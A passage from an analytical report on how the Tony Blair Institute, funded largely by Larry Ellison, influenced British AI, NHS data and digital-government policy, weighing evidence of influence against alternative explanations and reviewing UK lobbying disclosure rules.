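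Clifford and TBI differed most clearly over who should drive adoption. Clifford told departments to look for promising tools, try them in pilots and expand the successful ones. TBI wanted Mission Control in Downing Street to direct the work, with the Treasury's support. Starmer instead moved the central digital teams into DSIT and made Clifford his AI adviser, with a team spread across DSIT and Downing Street.

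By January 2026, ministers counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met, according to a progress report with the same title, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). They had designated five growth zones and set aside up to £500 million for British AI companies. An action can count as met once a programme has begun, and the government had yet to build most of the promised computing capacity.

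### Texts, staff and ministers

The overlap between the two texts is weak evidence of influence, because many people in British technology policy wanted more computing power and better data. The acknowledgements are better evidence. *Governing in the Age of AI* thanks Clifford for reviewing the paper, along with Patrick Vallance, who became science minister that July. Clifford therefore knew TBI's proposals before he wrote his own, though he may have contributed some of the shared ideas himself as a reviewer.

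Staff moves between the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) and government provide stronger evidence. Tom Westgarth, who co-wrote the June 2023 report, also co-wrote the May 2024 paper, according to TBI's *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024). Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin report in *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair* that he then joined the small DSIT team working on the Action Plan while TBI paid his salary. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* quotes the LinkedIn profile of a TBI employee who claimed a key role in drafting the plan during an 11-month secondment. It also reports that TBI hired a senior civil servant responsible for the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to the same job. Such an arrangement may fall outside the rules meant to stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues.

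Secondments bring in expertise that the civil service finds hard to recruit, and TBI had argued for more of them. But a person who helps draft a policy has opportunities that no lobbyist gets, including a say in the first version. Only the drafts could show which recommendations Westgarth influenced.

Kirsty Innes ran TBI's digital government unit, then moved to Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer, as director of technology policy. In September 2025 she joined DSIT as a special adviser, a political appointee who works for a minister. Her career shows that TBI's former staff were in demand, though by then she had also worked on policy for Labour Together.

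The third kind of evidence is access to ministers. Kyle had been an adviser during Blair's second term, and Blair met him privately after Kyle became technology secretary. According to documents that Geoghegan and colleagues obtained, Blair told him there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth" than AI. He also stressed the importance of the National Data Library and encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research company that Larry Ellison funds.

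Labour's manifesto had given few details of the library beyond its name, so its design was open. Some people wanted data from across government in a form that AI models could learn from, while others wanted to limit the pooling of records to protect privacy. TBI published a paper on the subject in February 2025. In May, Kyle emailed his officials, telling them to work with TBI on the project and "attaching the initial scoping work from TBI". The email is the best single piece of evidence for TBI's influence on Starmer's government, because it shows a minister giving TBI's work to the people designing a policy. Labour had adopted the policy a year earlier, however, so the email is not evidence that TBI caused it.

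The National Data Library received more than £100 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it had published guidelines on preparing government data for AI and asked researchers and companies which data they needed. When asked about TBI, the government said it engages with a "wide range of stakeholders" and publishes lists of ministers' meetings.

### The single front door to NHS data

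Health data allow a closer test, because TBI made a specific proposal and the government later did something similar. In May 2024, TBI called for "two radical actions" in the health report of its New National Purpose series. The first was to let researchers and companies apply for NHS data in one place, instead of approaching many separate bodies. The second was to have an organisation outside the NHS host the data, under government control.

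Less than two months after the election, Charlotte Refsum, TBI's director of health policy, met Felix Greaves, who led digital policy at the Department of Health. He asked her to help design a large public consultation on GP records and a digital health identity. According to his briefing note, he was to say that the department had to "learn lessons" from earlier data projects that had turned the public against sharing records with companies. Refsum then joined an official working group on data and technology for the government's ten-year health plan.

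The plan, published in July 2025, included a Health Data Research Service offering "a single, secure gateway to health and care data". Wellcome, a medical research charity, would host it. Wellcome and the government committed up to £600 million, most of it from the government. By January 2026 the service had a chair and a chief executive.

The timing and text make this look like a success for TBI, but ministers could have arrived at the front door without TBI's work, because specialists had been asking for simpler access for years. In his 2022 review for the government, Ben Goldacre recommended a small number of secure platforms and fewer overlapping approvals. Cathie Sudlow, a health-data researcher, also called for a national health data service and quicker access in a review she completed in November 2024 for England's chief medical officer and other senior officials.

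Hosting the data outside the NHS was the more distinctive idea, so it is a better test of TBI's influence, but here the match with government policy is looser. TBI wanted a state-controlled body, while the government chose a partnership with a charity that was also contributing money, which gave it a reason for the arrangement independent of TBI's advice. Refsum's place in the working group meant that TBI could argue for its design while officials were deciding. TBI was probably one of several advocates of the front door and may have made ministers more comfortable with a host outside the NHS.

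### Public doubts and a new prime minister

TBI's *Governing in the Age of AI* cited a survey in which 93 per cent of citizens were happy to share their data if public services became more proactive. In TBI's own 2025 poll with Ipsos of more than 3,700 adults, 39 per cent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent saw it as an opportunity. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* gives the first figure as 38 per cent. Lack of trust was the largest barrier to adoption. The two results are compatible, because people can want a faster benefits office and still fear for their jobs. But the savings TBI projected depended on employing up to a million fewer people, so some of the public had good reason to worry.

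TBI still had access to government in February 2026, when James Murray, the chief secretary to the Treasury, chaired a meeting on using AI across public services with TBI and technology companies including Faculty and IBM, according to Briefly's *Treasury calls in Blair thinktank to advise on using AI*. TBI had wanted the chief secretary to be put in charge of digital reform, a much larger role than chairing a meeting. Donald Campbell of Foxglove, a group that campaigns against abuses by technology companies, said the potential conflict of interest was "blindingly obvious". The Treasury defended the meeting, saying that engaging with the private sector could make services more efficient.

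Relations with the Labour Party were worse. On 26 May 2026 Blair published an essay calling for a new agenda for Britain, and in its title he accused the party of "playing with fire". Andy Burnham, previously mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer as prime minister that year. Blair continued to make his case, including in an article for the Observer, which the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagined State* page lists alongside the essay.

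In September TBI returned to the question of how government is organised with *Leading in the Age of AI*. The institute's *Shaping policy & debate* page summarises its argument as the need for "a stronger centre driving technological transformation across the state". A stronger centre makes sense because individual departments gain little from making their data usable by others, so someone above them has to insist on common standards and pay for the work.

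The main objection comes from Blair's own record in office. In 2002 his government began the National Programme for IT, which used large central contracts to buy electronic records for the NHS in England. Hospitals had little say in the choice of systems, contractors fell years behind or left, and a later government dismantled the programme in 2011. It cost nearly £10 billion in total. In 2024 TBI tried to avoid that mistake by recommending that departments choose their own uses of AI and build or buy tools that fit shared platforms. It is hard to give central government enough power to enforce common standards without letting it choose everyone's software.

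A strong centre also depends on the prime minister's attention, and a unit there can lose its authority when the prime minister changes. A department is more secure because it has its own budget, staff and minister, but it isn't permanent either. The government has since abolished DSIT and moved AI policy into a larger business department, separating it from digital government. The Institute for Government warned that this could reduce focus, expertise and coordination, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. TBI had spent two years arguing for closer links between AI policy and the running of public services, and its ties to ministers and officials were best documented at DSIT.

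## Larry Ellison, Oracle and the dispute over the institute's independence

TBI's largest known donor is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases, cloud computing and hospital-records systems. From 2021 to 2024 his foundation gave TBI a sum equal to about two-fifths of its turnover. Oracle sells to the British state and to governments that TBI advises, so TBI's recommendations about public data can affect Oracle's business.

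### What the foundation paid

American private foundations must report their grants to the tax authorities, so outsiders can trace Ellison's payments to TBI. Times Higher Education's *US tech billionaire unveils University of Oxford scholars scheme* reports a $33 million donation for 2021. Kindora's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* lists three later grants from tax filings, of $44 million, $52.5 million and $70 million. Kindora dates them 2023 to 2025, but the foundation's yearly totals in ProPublica's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* place each grant a year earlier.

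| Year | Foundation's payment to TBI ($m) | TBI's turnover ($m) | Payment as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33.0 | about 81.2 | 41% |
| 2022 | 44.0 | about 121.2 | 36% |
| 2023 | 52.5 | 145.3 | 36% |
| 2024 | 70.0 | 161.3 | 43% |

Both sets of figures are in dollars and cover calendar years, and the payments exclude pledges. TBI may have recorded a grant in a different year from the payment, so the share for all four years, 39 per cent, is more reliable than the share for any single year. In its summary for 2024, TBI credited a "diversified funding model" with strengthening its independence. It has other large sources of income, but its reserves at the end of 2024 were $33 million, less than half of Ellison's latest grant.

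The reported total of £257 million includes money that TBI had not yet received. Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine* breaks it down into $130 million for 2021 to 2023 and $218 million in later pledges, which add up to £257 million at about $1.35 to the pound. If the 2024 payment came out of those pledges, about $148 million was still unpaid at the end of that year. The foundation then had $117 million in assets and had received no new contributions in 2024. Ellison is its sole director, so he would probably have to contribute more himself to meet the pledges.

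Pledges can also distort the yearly figures. Intellispect's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* puts the foundation's 2022 awards at $318 million, although the foundation spent only $45 million that year. The $318 million appears to include grants promised for later years.

The filings list the purpose of the grants as "effective governance work in Africa". Benedict Macon-Cooney, TBI's chief policy strategist, has said donations are "ringfenced" and create no conflict of interest. If TBI keeps to that purpose, Ellison's money does not pay directly for its papers on the NHS. But a large grant for Africa leaves TBI freer to spend its other income in London. Former staff's most serious complaints about Oracle also concern Africa.

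### The partnership with Oracle

Blair and Ellison posed together in Downing Street in 2003, when Ellison gave supplies to 40 specialist schools. Ellison's foundation was funding Blair's work in Africa before it began making large grants to TBI. Granted AI's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* lists $10 million in 2020 for the Tony Blair Foundation in New York.

In November 2020 TBI and Oracle launched a cloud-based system for managing vaccination programmes, and Ghana, Rwanda and Sierra Leone were the first countries to adopt it. TBI had advisers inside the governments that might use Oracle's software. In 2022 Blair recorded a video for Oracle about their "shared vision to advance global health", in which he praised electronic health records "stored in one place". TBI later employed a partnership manager, who arranged visits by senior colleagues to Oracle's headquarters in Texas.

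*Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reported figures from the procurement analysts Tussell showing that Oracle earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector between the start of 2022 and September 2025. That is roughly £300 million a year. British departments were buying from Oracle long before TBI existed, so the figure measures what Oracle has at stake in British policy rather than what TBI has won for it.

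### The 2025 investigation

Two investigative newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, published their findings on TBI and Oracle in September 2025. They interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most on condition of anonymity, and used public records and documents obtained under freedom of information law. They wrote that there was no suggestion of illegality.

| Finding | TBI's reported answer |
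|---|---|
| By 2023 TBI and Oracle held joint retreats and regular joint calls, and Oracle staff asked about openings in client countries | They are "two separate entities" that collaborate to help some of the poorest countries |
| Awo Ablo came to sit on the boards of both TBI and Oracle | No specific answer |
| Staff felt pressure to promote Oracle to client governments | TBI does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other supplier |
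| Senior colleagues removed sections about risks from drafts, according to two employees | No specific answer |
| Free Oracle systems could leave governments with bills they cannot escape | The choice of supplier belongs to governments, and TBI stays out of procurement |

Outsiders can check the board seats, but the claims about pressure rest mostly on people's memories. The 29 people interviewed are few compared with a staff of nearly 800, and people who left unhappy are more likely to talk to a journalist. But more than a dozen of them had worked on policy for governments in nine countries, and several described the same pattern. One recalled that Kenyan officials had heard so many pitches for Oracle that they joked about "Uncle Larry". Another called TBI's work a "sales engine".

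Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst in TBI's Africa unit in 2022 and 2023, said under his own name that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about unreliable electricity and weak cybersecurity in countries adopting new systems. He described enthusiasm for technology in general, including drones and AI, so his account supports the complaint about neglected risks better than the complaint about Oracle.

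TBI's answer on procurement covers only part of the charge. Months before anyone writes a tender, an adviser in a president's office can influence what the government thinks it needs. If the adviser has already helped install one company's system, officials may see that company as the natural choice, and TBI can still truthfully say it took no part in the purchase.

Vendor lock-in develops in a similar way. A ministry accepts a free system, trains its staff on it, connects other software to it and stores years of records in it. By the time the supplier begins to charge, switching may cost more than paying. One former employee feared that Oracle's cloud services would end up "trapping" governments like this. In 2021, soon after becoming one of the first users of the vaccination system, Rwanda advertised for a new database system because of the "very high cost" of Oracle support and licences.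 This shows that the worry was realistic, although the tender concerned databases and is not evidence that the free vaccination system became expensive.

### From Dubai to the data library

In February 2025 Blair interviewed Ellison by video link at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Asked what governments should do about advanced AI, Ellison said a country must first "unify all of their data" for the AI model to use. He gave the NHS as an example, saying its data was valuable but too "fragmented". In its paper on the National Data Library, published two weeks later, TBI called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose".

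A fortnight is very little time to conceive and write a policy paper, so TBI had probably done most of the work before the two men spoke, although the sequence looks damaging. TBI had also made the same argument in its first report with Hague and its May 2024 paper on health data, and British specialists with no link to Oracle had made it too.

Those earlier papers do not settle the matter in TBI's favour, because they also date from after Ellison began giving. Blair's record in office is better evidence. His government began the NHS's National Programme for IT and legislated for identity cards backed by a central register, so he favoured joined-up public data long before he founded TBI. The Dubai exchange therefore shows that donor and recipient agree, and Ellison may have chosen to support TBI for that reason.

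Critics also point out that a later TBI paper recommended linking data from the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, all of which are Oracle customers. This adds little to their case, because Oracle has sold to so much of the British state that almost any plan to link large public databases would involve some of its customers.

### The comparison with Palantir

In its August 2024 paper on preparing the NHS for AI, TBI compared Oracle with a competitor, the American data company Palantir. Geoghegan and colleagues reported that the paper found "good reasons" for building new digital health records with an existing system that Oracle runs. TBI called Palantir's £330 million Federated Data Platform for the NHS "a controversial option" and said that progress had been slow, partly because privacy groups opposed it.

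The remarks about Palantir were fair, and donor influence is not needed to explain them. Doctors' organisations and privacy campaigners had fought the contract, and their opposition made it harder to give the platform a larger role. Building on a system that already works is also ordinary advice, since it saves money and spares staff from learning a new one.

Public controversy is a poor measure of how well software works, and Oracle's record has problems too. In 2023 the US Department of Veterans Affairs stopped introducing Oracle's hospital-records system at new sites after failures that put patients at risk. Anyone choosing between Oracle and Palantir would need to weigh that history as well as Palantir's reputation. TBI's general reply was that it works with technology companies because it believes in technology, and that its work with Oracle does not lead it to recommend products. That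 may be true of this paper, but readers cannot judge whether it is unless they know that Oracle's founder is TBI's largest known donor.

### Control, selection and trust

Critics of TBI often treat as one three claims that need different evidence. The most serious is that the donor dictates TBI's conclusions. Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, came close to making this claim when she told Agência Pública that ministers "listen to what TBI says – and what Oracle wants". It remains unproven for the British papers. No published document shows Ellison or Oracle instructing TBI what to write about Britain, and the testimony about sales pressure comes mainly from the advisory work abroad. Some of TBI's British advice would even make Oracle easier to replace, such as its proposal that every government system should have a documented way for others to connect to it.

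A donor can also change an institution without giving any orders, by paying for more of the people and subjects he likes. There is much better evidence for this than for direct orders. TBI's best-paid director earned $400,000 in 2018, and by 2023 the top salary was $1.26 million. Former staff say that consultants from McKinsey took senior posts and clashed with colleagues from humanitarian work, some of whom left. Over the same period, technology became part of most of TBI's advisory work.

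TBI's turn to technology began before Ellison's largest grants, so his money was not the only cause. In 2020 TBI staff were already drafting an AI policy for Ethiopia that proposed self-driving cars, although the country was close to civil war. One drafter wrote a puzzled margin comment about testing them there because the terrain was difficult. Ellison's donations allowed TBI's technology work to grow far beyond what rival think tanks could afford.

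The third claim, which does not depend on proof of influence, is that undisclosed interests weaken trust even when the advice is sound. Health data are especially sensitive because patients who suspect that an American company will profit can refuse to share their records and so ruin a well-designed scheme. Cori Crider, a lawyer who directs the Future of Tech Institute, supports better use of NHS data but warned that "what’s good for Larry Ellison may not be best for the NHS". Ellison's grants are on the public record, but few readers of a policy paper will look up an American tax return. The institute could easily address this by naming the donor and his interest beside any passage that discusses his company's products.

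Times Higher Education named Blair among the faculty of the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, a company he encouraged Peter Kyle to meet when Kyle was technology secretary.

### Corporate members at the Labour conference

In September 2026 the Financial Times and Democracy for Sale reported that TBI's Global Network for Change offered corporate memberships for $25,000. According to Amin and Geoghegan, TBI had never published the network's members, fees or benefits. Internal documents promised members "a more active role in selected policy programmes". A former employee recalled a colleague's warning not to make it sound as if companies were paying for access.

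TBI organised 21 events at that month's Labour conference in Liverpool, with 14 ministers due to speak. Uber's British policy director was to discuss self-driving cars with the roads minister, and the president of ServiceNow, a software company with defence contracts, was to introduce the defence secretary. In its programme, TBI said that both companies "supported" the events but did not mention that they belonged to the network.

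AI companies sponsored events too. Bright (2026) reported in *Tony Blair Institute Brings Gas-Guzzling Tech Giants to Labour Conference* that Google DeepMind paid for two sessions, including one on how AI could transform the state. OpenAI sponsored a conversation with Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, when the government had not yet decided whether to put binding rules on companies like OpenAI. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, attended a private reception held by TBI and OpenAI.

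TBI replied that, like other organisations, it used sponsorship to cover the cost of events, and that it had a "rigorous independence policy" for members and sponsors. Sponsored meetings are normal at British party conferences, but a source told Geoghegan that TBI was charging ten times the usual price of a conference stand, and that the buyers were companies that "need a way into government". If the source is right, the companies were paying for more than event space and branding. When Geoghegan sent further questions, TBI accused him of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" and said it would no longer engage with him on the matter.

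Ian Blackford, a former Scottish National Party MP who sits on the Ethics and Integrity Commission, gave the closest thing to an official reaction. The commission advises the prime minister on standards in public life. Blackford considered sponsored fringe events acceptable but said of companies paying for access that "simply it’s wrong".

### What a think tank has to disclose

Zack Polanski, the leader of the Green Party of England and Wales, wrote a letter in 2026 demanding disclosure of contacts with TBI. British law requires think tanks to disclose little about such contacts. The Lobbying Act of 2014 created a public register, but only for consultant lobbyists, who approach the government on behalf of paying clients. Spotlight on Corruption's *Lobbying review* lists exemptions for people who lobby for their own employer, organisations not registered for value added tax, and those that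 lobby only "incidentally" to their main work. As a result, the register covers about 4 per cent of lobbyists.

A think tank that argues for its own policies therefore has nothing to register. TBI would come closer to having to register if it took a fee from a company and then lobbied a minister on that company's behalf, but it says it does not lobby for members. TBI may be correct in saying that it broke no rules, but that does not answer its critics, who mostly object that the rules are too narrow.

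Government departments publish quarterly lists of meetings that ministers and the most senior officials hold with outside organisations. Below directors general, the lists include only some directors, mainly in commercial and finance posts, as Spotlight on Corruption (2026) explained in evidence to the commission. Special advisers have to declare only their meetings with media executives, so Kirsty Innes, as a special adviser at DSIT, would not have had to report a meeting with her former TBI colleagues. The lists also do not cover informal conversations at a party conference.

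In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission (2026) proposed a much wider system. As Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) summarises it, everyone who lobbies the government, including think tanks, would have to register and state whom they met, what they wanted and how they were funded. Departments would publish meetings monthly, including special advisers' meetings and informal ones at conferences, along with WhatsApp messages from lobbyists. The commission suggested raising the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000.

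Under these rules, TBI would have to explain its funding in the same place as its contacts with ministers, so readers could see Ellison's grants alongside a meeting about NHS data. The wider register would need legislation, but ministers could improve their own lists without it. Spotlight on Corruption also wants the government to publish secondments, a step the commission did not recommend. Without that change, a secondment like Tom Westgarth's could remain undisclosed.
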